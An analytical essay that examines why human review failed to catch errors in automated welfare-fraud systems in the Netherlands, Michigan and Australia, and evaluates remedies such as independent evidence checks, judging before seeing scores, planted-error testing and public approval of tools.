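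One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Not being Dutch raised the score, though never enough to trigger a check on its own. Foreigners need a right to live in the Netherlands to qualify, but the model had no indicator for that right. It used citizenship instead, which grouped lawful residents with people who might not be eligible. The regulator ruled this discriminatory and unlawful. It could document the indicator's use from March 2016 to October 2018, while the tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013. Staff removed it when retraining showed that it no longer helped predict incorrect applications.

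The reviewing officials could examine the application, phone the parent or ask for documents, but they could not see why the model had selected a case. Hiding a score can make a reviewer more independent, as the DWP intended with its model for benefit advances. But because the Dutch officials could not see the reasons for a score, they could not discount the part that came from citizenship. An official might have noticed that many of her cases involved foreigners, but she could not have known that the model was partly responsible.

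A high score could delay a payment and lead to a demand for documents, but the financial ruin came mostly from how officials responded to mistakes. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how officials reclaimed all the benefit already paid and stopped further payments if a childcare contract was missing a signature or a parent had paid their own share late or only in part.

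In an invented example, a family's childcare costs €20,000 a year. The state pays €18,000 and the parents owe €2,000, but they pay only €1,500. A proportionate rule would entitle them to 90% of the €19,500 the provider received, or €17,550, so they would repay €450. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they must repay all €18,000.

Officials could also label such parents as fraudsters. If those parents had to repay more than €3,000, the tax authority automatically recorded deliberate intent or gross negligence and would not let them pay in instalments. In the example, the €500 shortfall led to a debt of €18,000, and the tax authority treated the size of that debt as evidence of intent. Poorer families often owed more because they had received more. The model could have correctly flagged a mistake in the application, and the reviewer could have confirmed it, but neither step would have established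 that anyone had committed fraud.

Many families came under suspicion without being selected by the model. A separate team looked for organised fraud, often by childcare agencies, after tips from the police, health services or other tax officials. The tax authority told the regulator that the model did not choose these cases, although investigators sometimes looked up the families' scores. *Toeslaggerelateerde CAF-zaken* (2020), by the government's auditors, Auditdienst Rijk, records that the authority stopped current payments to some parents after investigating a childminding agency. In another case described by Amnesty International, a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals led officials to investigate all 6,047 applicants of that nationality. The people in the original alert made up at most 2.5% of those investigated.

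The model was responsible for some discriminatory selection, while the recovery rule turned small mistakes into ruinous debts, even for families the model never selected. A fairer recovery rule would have prevented most of the financial damage, but foreigners would still have been more likely to face delays and requests for documents. Amnesty, which campaigns for a ban on such models in benefit fraud detection, acknowledges that this one was only part of the scandal. It also points to a financial incentive, because the tax authority had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud controls.

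The regulator learned about possible discrimination from a tip in April 2017. That July, the tax authority told it that nationality was not a reason for extra checks. Nearly two years later, the head of the benefits office admitted that the authority's answers had been wrong or incomplete. The national ombudsman had criticised the harsh treatment of 232 families in 2017, but the scandal became widely known only in 2018. A parliamentary inquiry called the families' treatment an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month. By mid-2021, about 42,000 parents and carers had come forward, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 each.

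### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

MiDAS went further than Robodebt because it produced findings that people had lied, as well as that they owed money. It compared employers' records with unemployment claims to find discrepancies, and it used a version of income averaging. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the system could spread a worker's wages for a quarter evenly over every week, even if the worker had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them. Someone who earned $5,200 in four weeks and then lost his job would appear to have earned $400 a week throughout the 13-week quarter.

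MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire. According to *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020), the system automatically determined that claimants had committed fraud if they did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post. It made the same determination if they chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also said that they had not meant to give false information. MiDAS had no way of determining intent. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, and the agency collected it from tax refunds and wages.

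In one woman's case, MiDAS recorded wages of $733.45 for every week from April to June 2014. It calculated an overpayment of $4,706 and added a penalty of $18,824. The identical amounts suggest averaging, which could make an assumed wage look precise. She later admitted fraud in an agreement with the agency while she was bankrupt, so her case does not show that averaging led to a false accusation.

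Staff handled some cases but applied the same rules, which required an examiner to find fraud if a claimant had not returned the form. A consulting firm had urged the agency to change a culture in which staff thought fraud findings were too harsh. But the firm also recommended that an examiner review each decision the system proposed, and get a manager's approval to depart from it. This would have made it harder for examiners to disagree with the system than to agree, as in the Polish job centres, but the agency went further and let the computer issue decisions by itself.

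Michelle Davison's file shows how little a human check could add. Employees' names appear beside almost every step. The agency sent her questionnaire to an address where she says she no longer lived, and the post office returned a later notice as undeliverable. She then phoned the agency with a new address. It did not resend the questionnaire, and about two weeks later it issued another fraud finding. She won her appeal in 2017.

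The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, two months after the state's auditor published a critical report. Bridge Michigan credits Steve Gray, then an advocate for claimants and later the agency's director, with exposing the system's flaws.

### What the 93% and 44% measure

A first state review found that 93% of the fraud findings it examined were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Associated Press (2017) reported that this review covered 22,427 findings that the computer had made by itself. The agency then examined more computer-made findings, as well as cases that staff had handled. The table combines the first review with two later announcements from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) and *Michigan's unemployment agency completes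 review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the original finding | When the agency reported | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | By January 2017 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer with some staff involvement | May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Computer alone | August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

The August counts are the most complete. If they include everything in the first review, the agency reversed about 75% of the remaining computer-only findings, which explains why the overall reversal rate fell from 93% to 85%. Either way, the agency withdrew about 44,000 accusations of fraud.

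Claimants whose findings were reversed were not necessarily entitled to the money. The agency said that in most of these cases, people had received benefits they should not have had but had not intended to commit fraud. The penalty, however, resulted from the accusation of lying rather than from the overpayment.

Some reversals also reflected a lack of evidence. By May, 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement were due to averaged wages. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed averaging to establish fraud, so the agency dropped these cases unless the employer supplied week-by-week wages, which employers often didn't. A few of these claimants may really have hidden their earnings.

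The error rate was 44% in cases that investigators handled and 85% in those they did not, but the investigators may not have caused the difference. The agency did not assign cases to them at random, and may have sent them those with the strongest evidence or those in which claimants had replied. The review also covered only people who received a penalty, so it excluded anyone whom investigators cleared.

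The published figures are compatible with investigators who caught no errors and with investigators who caught most of them. If 44% of the accusations were already wrong when they reached the investigators, the investigators could have approved every one and produced the same 44% error rate. If instead 85% were wrong at the start, as in the computer-only cases, then of every 100 accusations, 85 would be false and 15 true. Investigators who kept all 15 true ones and ended up with a 44% error rate must have kept about 12 false ones. They would have caught the other 73, or 86% of the false accusations.

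It is also unclear how much work people did in the cases the agency counted as human decisions. In one file the court discussed, an employee typed in a claimant's old answers and opened the cases, and the computer closed them about four hours later. In another, an agency witness said an examiner had made the findings, although the log recorded automatic changes, seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. If the agency counted many cases like these as human decisions, the 44% may be a poor measure of what a careful investigator could do.

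Even so, the 44% shows that involving staff did not make the findings reliable. The agency reversed almost 10,000 accusations that an investigator had handled.

### Who had to prove what

An agency that accuses someone of owing money normally has to prove it. All three programmes reversed this *burden of proof* by making the accused person show that she owed nothing or had done nothing wrong. Asking her first makes some sense, because she usually knows most about her own work and childcare, but it becomes dangerous when she does not answer.

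Failing to answer an agency's letter is weak evidence that a person was overpaid. Suppose that 60% of overpaid people don't reply, and neither do 50% of those paid correctly. Silence then multiplies the odds of an overpayment by only 1.2. For the invented fraud detector described earlier, 27% of flags were correct, and that share would rise to just 31% among flagged people who did not reply. Even if silence proved that an overpayment had occurred, it would not prove intent.

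Innocent people had many reasons not to reply. Some of MiDAS's targets had stopped claiming benefits long before and no longer checked their online accounts, while others had moved. Michigan's new questionnaire did not explain the facts behind the suspicion or warn that ignoring the form would lead to a finding of fraud. Some eligible parents later also did not answer HMRC's child benefit letters.

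Replying was not always enough. Dutch parents who asked which document was missing often got no explanation. Robodebt covered benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to the official summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, so a person might need payslips from an employer she had left years before. Michigan's review suggests these could be hard to get, because employers often failed to provide weekly wage figures even to a state agency, which had more power to insist than a former employee would.

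Reversing the burden of proof also hid the tools' mistakes from the agencies. If an innocent person did not reply or appeal, her case stayed on file as a debt or a fraud and looked like a success. In the Netherlands, the model learned from earlier applications, so any mistaken finding used in training could also affect the scores of later families.

### Were these really failures of law and management?

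A defender of such tools could blame the laws and the managers rather than the data and the supervisors. Australian ministers and officials ignored legal advice, Dutch officials enforced a harsh repayment rule, and Michigan punished people for not returning a form. On this view, a government with better laws and managers could use the same kinds of tool safely.

The argument is strongest for the Netherlands, where the recovery rule would have ruined families even if officials had chosen them at random. But it does not excuse including citizenship in the risk model, which was a fault in both the data and how the tax authority used them.

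It works less well for Robodebt, because the legal fault and the data fault were the same. Averaging was unlawful because it assumed what people earned each fortnight, when the law required their actual earnings. Even if the Australian parliament had authorised the method, the woman in the example would still have faced a $5,200 debt for months when she had no income.

In Michigan, managers wrote rules that required examiners to find fraud when a claimant did not reply, so even an examiner who followed the rules perfectly would have reached the wrong answer. Examiners with more discretion could have done better in some cases, since about 1,000 of the reversals in staff-handled cases by May 2017 had come from contacting the claimant and getting new information.

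The Australian tribunal is the best evidence that human reviewers can detect an error without stopping it. Its members examined cases independently and rejected averaging. But the department did not have to apply their reasoning to anyone except the person who had appealed, and for years it chose not to.

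## What makes supervision work better?

A remedy has to fit the reason a review failed. An official who has no evidence against a flag needs different help from one who has the evidence but no time to read it. Even good reviewers change little if the agency ignores their findings, as Robodebt showed. Some remedies therefore change how an official handles a case, while others change how the agency chooses and monitors its tools.

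### Independent evidence before any penalty

The most direct remedy is to require officials to check a second source, such as the person concerned or an independent database, before they take an adverse action. This helps reviewers who would otherwise see only the record that produced the flag.

The evidence for this comes from practice rather than randomised trials. In HMRC's child benefit pilot, the payroll check removed about 13% of the matches before anyone lost money. If each check took five minutes and an hour of staff time cost £25, checking 10,000 such matches would cost about £21,000 and spare about 1,260 families a wrongful suspension, at less than £17 per family.

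Officials are more likely to check when checking is easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations of an AI's advice made people less likely to over-rely on it only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the task alone. An agency could make checking easier by showing the payroll record beside the flag instead of in a separate system.

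The number of checks a reviewer can make also matters. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer looked for wrong figures that researchers had planted in short financial reports. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line of the companies' accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. The experiment did not test people, but an official who has time to open only one of several records has a similar problem.

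### Judging the case before seeing the score

Reviewers who see the tool's answer first may look for reasons to agree with it. An agency can prevent this by requiring them to record their own judgement before they see the answer. Psychologists call this and similar ways of interrupting quick acceptance *cognitive forcing functions*. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these functions in an experiment with 199 people. The functions reduced overreliance on the AI more than simple explanations did, although people who enjoy mental effort benefited more than others. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

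Later results conflict. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment with 240 trainee teachers, in which those who judged first were less easily misled. But *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric violence-risk decisions, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused. The violence-risk task is closer than the teachers' task to the work of officials who use risk scores.

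Judging a case before seeing the tool's advice can also be a disadvantage when the tool is good. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of AI help with diagnosis, clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second, a difference that could be due to chance. But those who saw it first did about 9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87% and clinicians without it scored 75%, so the clinicians in the trial got little bad advice. By contrast, half the AI recommendations given to the trainee teachers were misleading.

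An agency therefore needs to know how often its tool is wrong before it decides whether officials should see the score first or judge the case first. Judging first is also slow, because the official has to work through each case without the tool. As a compromise, the agency could require this only for a random sample of cases. It would then have the official's first opinion, the score and the final decision for each of those cases, and could measure how often the score changed the official's mind.

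### Time, authority and paperwork

Polish counsellors had about five minutes for each interview, and seeing the score later would not have given them more time. Regulators limit the workload in at least one comparable job. The EU lets airport security staff inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. A benefits agency would need to limit cases per day, and could look for the right limit by randomly varying caseloads and counting errors.

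Giving officials more time to review cases helps little if they are afraid to disagree with the system. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Their framework lists time, resources and clear responsibilities among the conditions for effective oversight, but they did not test how much each matters. For a caseworker, authority would mean being able to cancel a suspension herself without her manager counting overrides against her.

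Requiring the same paperwork for agreeing with the tool as for overriding it would remove another reason to agree. The Polish software required a written justification only from counsellors who changed a profile. An agency could require one sentence for every decision, naming the evidence the official consulted. At 30 seconds a sentence, someone who handles 60 cases a day would spend half an hour on this. Staff might paste in stock phrases, but an auditor could check whether they had opened the record they named. Equal paperwork is only a proposal, and Green lists written justifications for overrides among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate.

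### Second opinions

Child protection teams in Colorado used a score well, but the trial there did not compare teams with individuals. A second reviewer probably adds most when she does not know what the first one decided. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a public crime laboratory, has tried this with its firearms examiners. Normally a second examiner can read the first one's notes and conclusions. The laboratory hid them in 40 cases, and the two examiners initially disagreed in eight (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). They resolved all eight through discussion, but they may have agreed on a wrong answer.

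Adding reviewers also helps more when they make different mistakes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also increase with more reviewers. Since a second opinion can double the cost of a review, an agency might reserve it for actions that could do the most harm.

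### Training on known errors

The evidence suggests that training, the usual remedy for automation bias, can reduce it but not eliminate it. The bias can be strong even in experts. In one study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

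An agency also cannot assume that staff will learn from their mistakes on the job. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. Caseworkers often get no such evidence, because they never hear what happened to the person. Training may work better if it uses real cases that the agency's own tool got wrong. Colorado's managers used such cases to teach staff where their score would mislead them, but nobody tested that training separately from the rest of the programme.

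### Planting errors

An agency can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by adding cases with known answers to their ordinary work. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposed this for people who use AI advice but did not test it. Airports and crime laboratories have done something similar for years.

Airport software inserts images of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray pictures of real bags, and records whether the screener notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport, along with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through. Screeners who found more of the planted images also did better in the covert tests, so the planted images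 measure a useful skill.

The scores require a lot of data, though. On average, a screener had to see about 125 planted images before the airport could roughly compare her with her colleagues. If the result has consequences for the screener, Buser and colleagues recommend a more reliable score, which took at least 214 images and ideally 481. An agency needs far fewer per person to assess a whole office. If 30 caseworkers each received ten planted errors, the agency could use the 300 results to estimate the office's catch rate to within roughly six percentage points.

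Planted errors can be too easy to catch. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), professional screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic in some way. Screeners at the airport Buser studied also found a larger share of planted images than of real items in covert tests. An agency should treat its score on planted errors as an optimistic estimate and use it mainly to compare offices or track changes.

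Houston's laboratory hides tests of its analysts among their ordinary cases, and aims to make these planted cases 5% of its work. *Blind testing in firearms* explains that people may behave differently when they know they are being tested, which can inflate their accuracy. Analysts get a gift card for spotting a planted case and pay a dollar for a wrong guess. By the end of 2018, they had completed 901 planted cases and recognised only 51, some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat to be a police officer's.

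All 901 results were satisfactory, so either the analysts were very good or the tests were not hard enough. But the tests revealed a weak procedure when a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint work, and the laboratory added a third check. Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff.

A welfare agency that tests caseworkers with planted flags would have to include correct flags as well as wrong ones, because otherwise a caseworker who rejected every flag would get a perfect score. The tests may also improve the reviews, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Planting makes wrong flags more common, and the results tell staff when they have missed one.

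### Errors that never reach a reviewer

An agency could log the tool's output, the official's decision and any later findings about the case, for accepted flags as well as rejected ones, instead of only counting overrides. Green suggests searching such records for racial disparities, which are hard to see in single cases. The agency should also keep measuring after the pilot. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) reviews evidence that people's trust in a tool changes as they see how it performs.

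A log of reviewed cases doesn't show what the tool missed, so staff also have to look at cases it did not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) describes a simulation of food stamp reviews in which officials corrected 80% of the real errors that AI flagged. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 met it when ordinary reviews of unflagged cases were added. When the AI flagged every error it could detect, the counts were 21 and 27. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions. Extra reviews also inconvenience honest claimants, though an agency could limit this by checking records it already holds before it contacts anyone.

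Technical settings can also determine which cases a reviewer sees. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to sort 1,200 parliamentary questions to British prime ministers into 21 topics. Each of eight reasonable setups agreed with human coders on about 68% to 70% of questions. UK guidance describes sending uncertain outputs to human reviewers, so Yorke applied a rule to all eight setups that referred any answer with a confidence score below 0.99. The share of answers referred ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, depending on the setup.

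If the human coders were right, the share of errors a reviewer would have seen can be calculated from Yorke's accuracy figures. In the default version, the rule referred 36% of answers, including about two-thirds of the errors. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the rule referred 0.9% of answers, including fewer than 2% of the errors, so even a perfect reviewer could not have corrected the rest.

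Yorke's method of extracting the scores sometimes measured confidence before the model had reached its final answer, which may explain part of the gap. No reviewers took part, and the task was not a benefit decision. But an agency could make the same technical mistake and still truthfully say that a person checks every uncertain case.

### Case summaries written by language models

A reviewer may also depend on software for the evidence she uses to judge a flag. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people involved in British public services. One described a social worker who had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary "called out something completely different", and the interviewee thought the client might not have got the right care plan if the social worker had not read it.

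This is a second-hand account of one near miss. Lyu and colleagues report that councils rarely discuss error rates. Managers may not know which summaries came from a machine. Interviewees said that council staff secretly pasted case notes into public chatbots, and one counted more than a thousand monthly ChatGPT users in a council's traffic.

Omissions are especially hard to catch. A caseworker can check a wrong income in a summary against a payslip, but if the summary leaves out a phone call in which the claimant gave a new address, nothing in the text prompts her to look for the call. She may then conclude that the claimant ignored the agency's letters. Litvak's test included 100 planted errors, and the seven that no AI system found were all deletions.

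A second summary from the same model only weakly confirms the first. On 191 questions, about 16% of the total, all eight of Yorke's versions gave the same answer and contradicted the human coders. It would be safer to require the official to open the original documents before any adverse action, and to link each statement in the summary to its source. The agency could test this rule by deleting an important fact from some summaries and counting how many reviewers noticed. Reading the originals would use some of the time the summaries save, but the agency could still rely on summaries alone for decisions that harm nobody.

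### Public registers

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. A register can help outsiders discover that a tool exists and ask how officials supervise it, though it cannot improve any single review. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studied one Dutch city's register, which listed 18 systems in use. The entry for one system, which helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare, described the data, the relevant laws, the caseworker's role and how to complain.

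Eight people from the city, local ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups then mapped how the system worked. They identified dangers that the register alone would not have revealed, including wrongful refusals, declining performance and people's inability to contest a wrong decision. Rotterdam's auditors concluded that it was unclear whom the register was meant to inform. De Troya and colleagues also cite Nieuwenhuizen (2025), who found that registers have a "disciplinary effect" inside agencies because staff have to list their tools and think about the risks. A register would be more useful to outsiders if it gave the share of wrong flags that reviewers catch.

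### Green's public approval

Green's *institutional oversight* has two stages, both of which come before an agency starts using a tool. In the first, the agency writes a report on whether the tool suits the decision. Green would ban some uses outright, such as police face recognition. For the others, the case for a tool is weaker the more the decision needs individual judgement and the less reliable the tool is. The report must also contain evidence that people can supervise the tool. Green suggests experiments first with members of the public, then with the officials who would use the tool.

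In the second stage, the public or an elected body approves or rejects the plan. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the city council discusses the report at an open meeting before voting. For state and federal agencies, he proposes the procedure that American regulators already follow for new rules, in which they publish a draft and respond to comments.

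Experiments cost money and delay rollouts. HMRC credits its first child benefit rollout with £60 million of savings, which a year of experiments would have postponed. Small agencies may not be able to afford experiments, and one person interviewed by Lyu and colleagues said best practice was only for councils with enough capacity. Agencies could share the cost by testing a common tool together, or collect the evidence during a small rollout that suspends nobody's payments.

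Capture is harder to prevent. The agency that wants the tool would also write the report, and it can choose flattering measurements. Yorke raised the default version's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any answers, by leaving out the questions on which the eight versions disagreed. Yorke proposes a short assurance record that states which cases the agency excluded, what it did not test, who is responsible and what would trigger further action. An evaluator chosen by neither the agency nor the vendor would be a stronger protection. Elected bodies can also approve harsh tools because voters want them. Dutch politicians were demanding action on benefit fraud when the tax authority introduced its risk model.

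Green found no policy that required agencies to test supervision before adopting a tool, so his full proposal has no track record. HMRC's unreported changes after its pilot suggest adding a rule that approval lapses when the agency makes a major change.

### A test an agency could run

A benefits agency could test whether its reviewers catch more errors when they see payroll records beside each flag. It could draw 600 flags at random and assign half to its usual review and half to review with payroll records. A separate specialist team would then establish the facts of every case from independent evidence, without knowing what the reviewers had decided. Nobody would lose money until the specialists had finished. The specialists would also check 600 randomly chosen claims that the tool had not flagged.

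| Quantity | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Wrong flags | Share of sampled flags that the specialists find to be wrong |
| Errors caught | Share of wrong flags that reviewers reject |
| Errors added | Share of correct flags that reviewers reject |
| Errors missed by the tool | Share of unflagged claims that the specialists find to be wrong |
| Cost | Staff minutes per case, and days that claimants wait |

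If half the flags were wrong, each group would contain about 150 wrong ones. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 11 percentage points, small enough to detect a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of wrong flags caught.

During a test, reviewers should see as many flags as they would in normal work. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who responds more to recommendations the more often she sees them, so a test with fewer flags could underestimate how much staff will defer to the tool. The agency should also repeat the test after six months, when the tool is no longer new to staff.

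The rule for stopping needs a limit, which elected politicians should set in public before the test begins. It would apply to this share:

*share wrongly penalised = wrong flags accepted ÷ all flags accepted*

Suppose the limit is 5% innocent people among those penalised. If reviewers in one group catch 60% of the 150 wrong flags and mistakenly reject 10% of the 150 correct ones, they accept 60 wrong flags and 135 correct ones. About 31% of the people penalised would be innocent, so the agency would have to stop suspending payments based on these reviews. It could still use the flags to choose whom to contact. To meet the limit, reviewers would have to catch about 95% of the wrong flags.

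If the tool passes, the agency should apply the same rule to a new random sample every few months, and whenever it changes the data, the letters or the staff. Some samples will exceed the limit by chance and cause an unnecessary pause. The agency can shorten the pause by having the specialists check a larger sample straight away.
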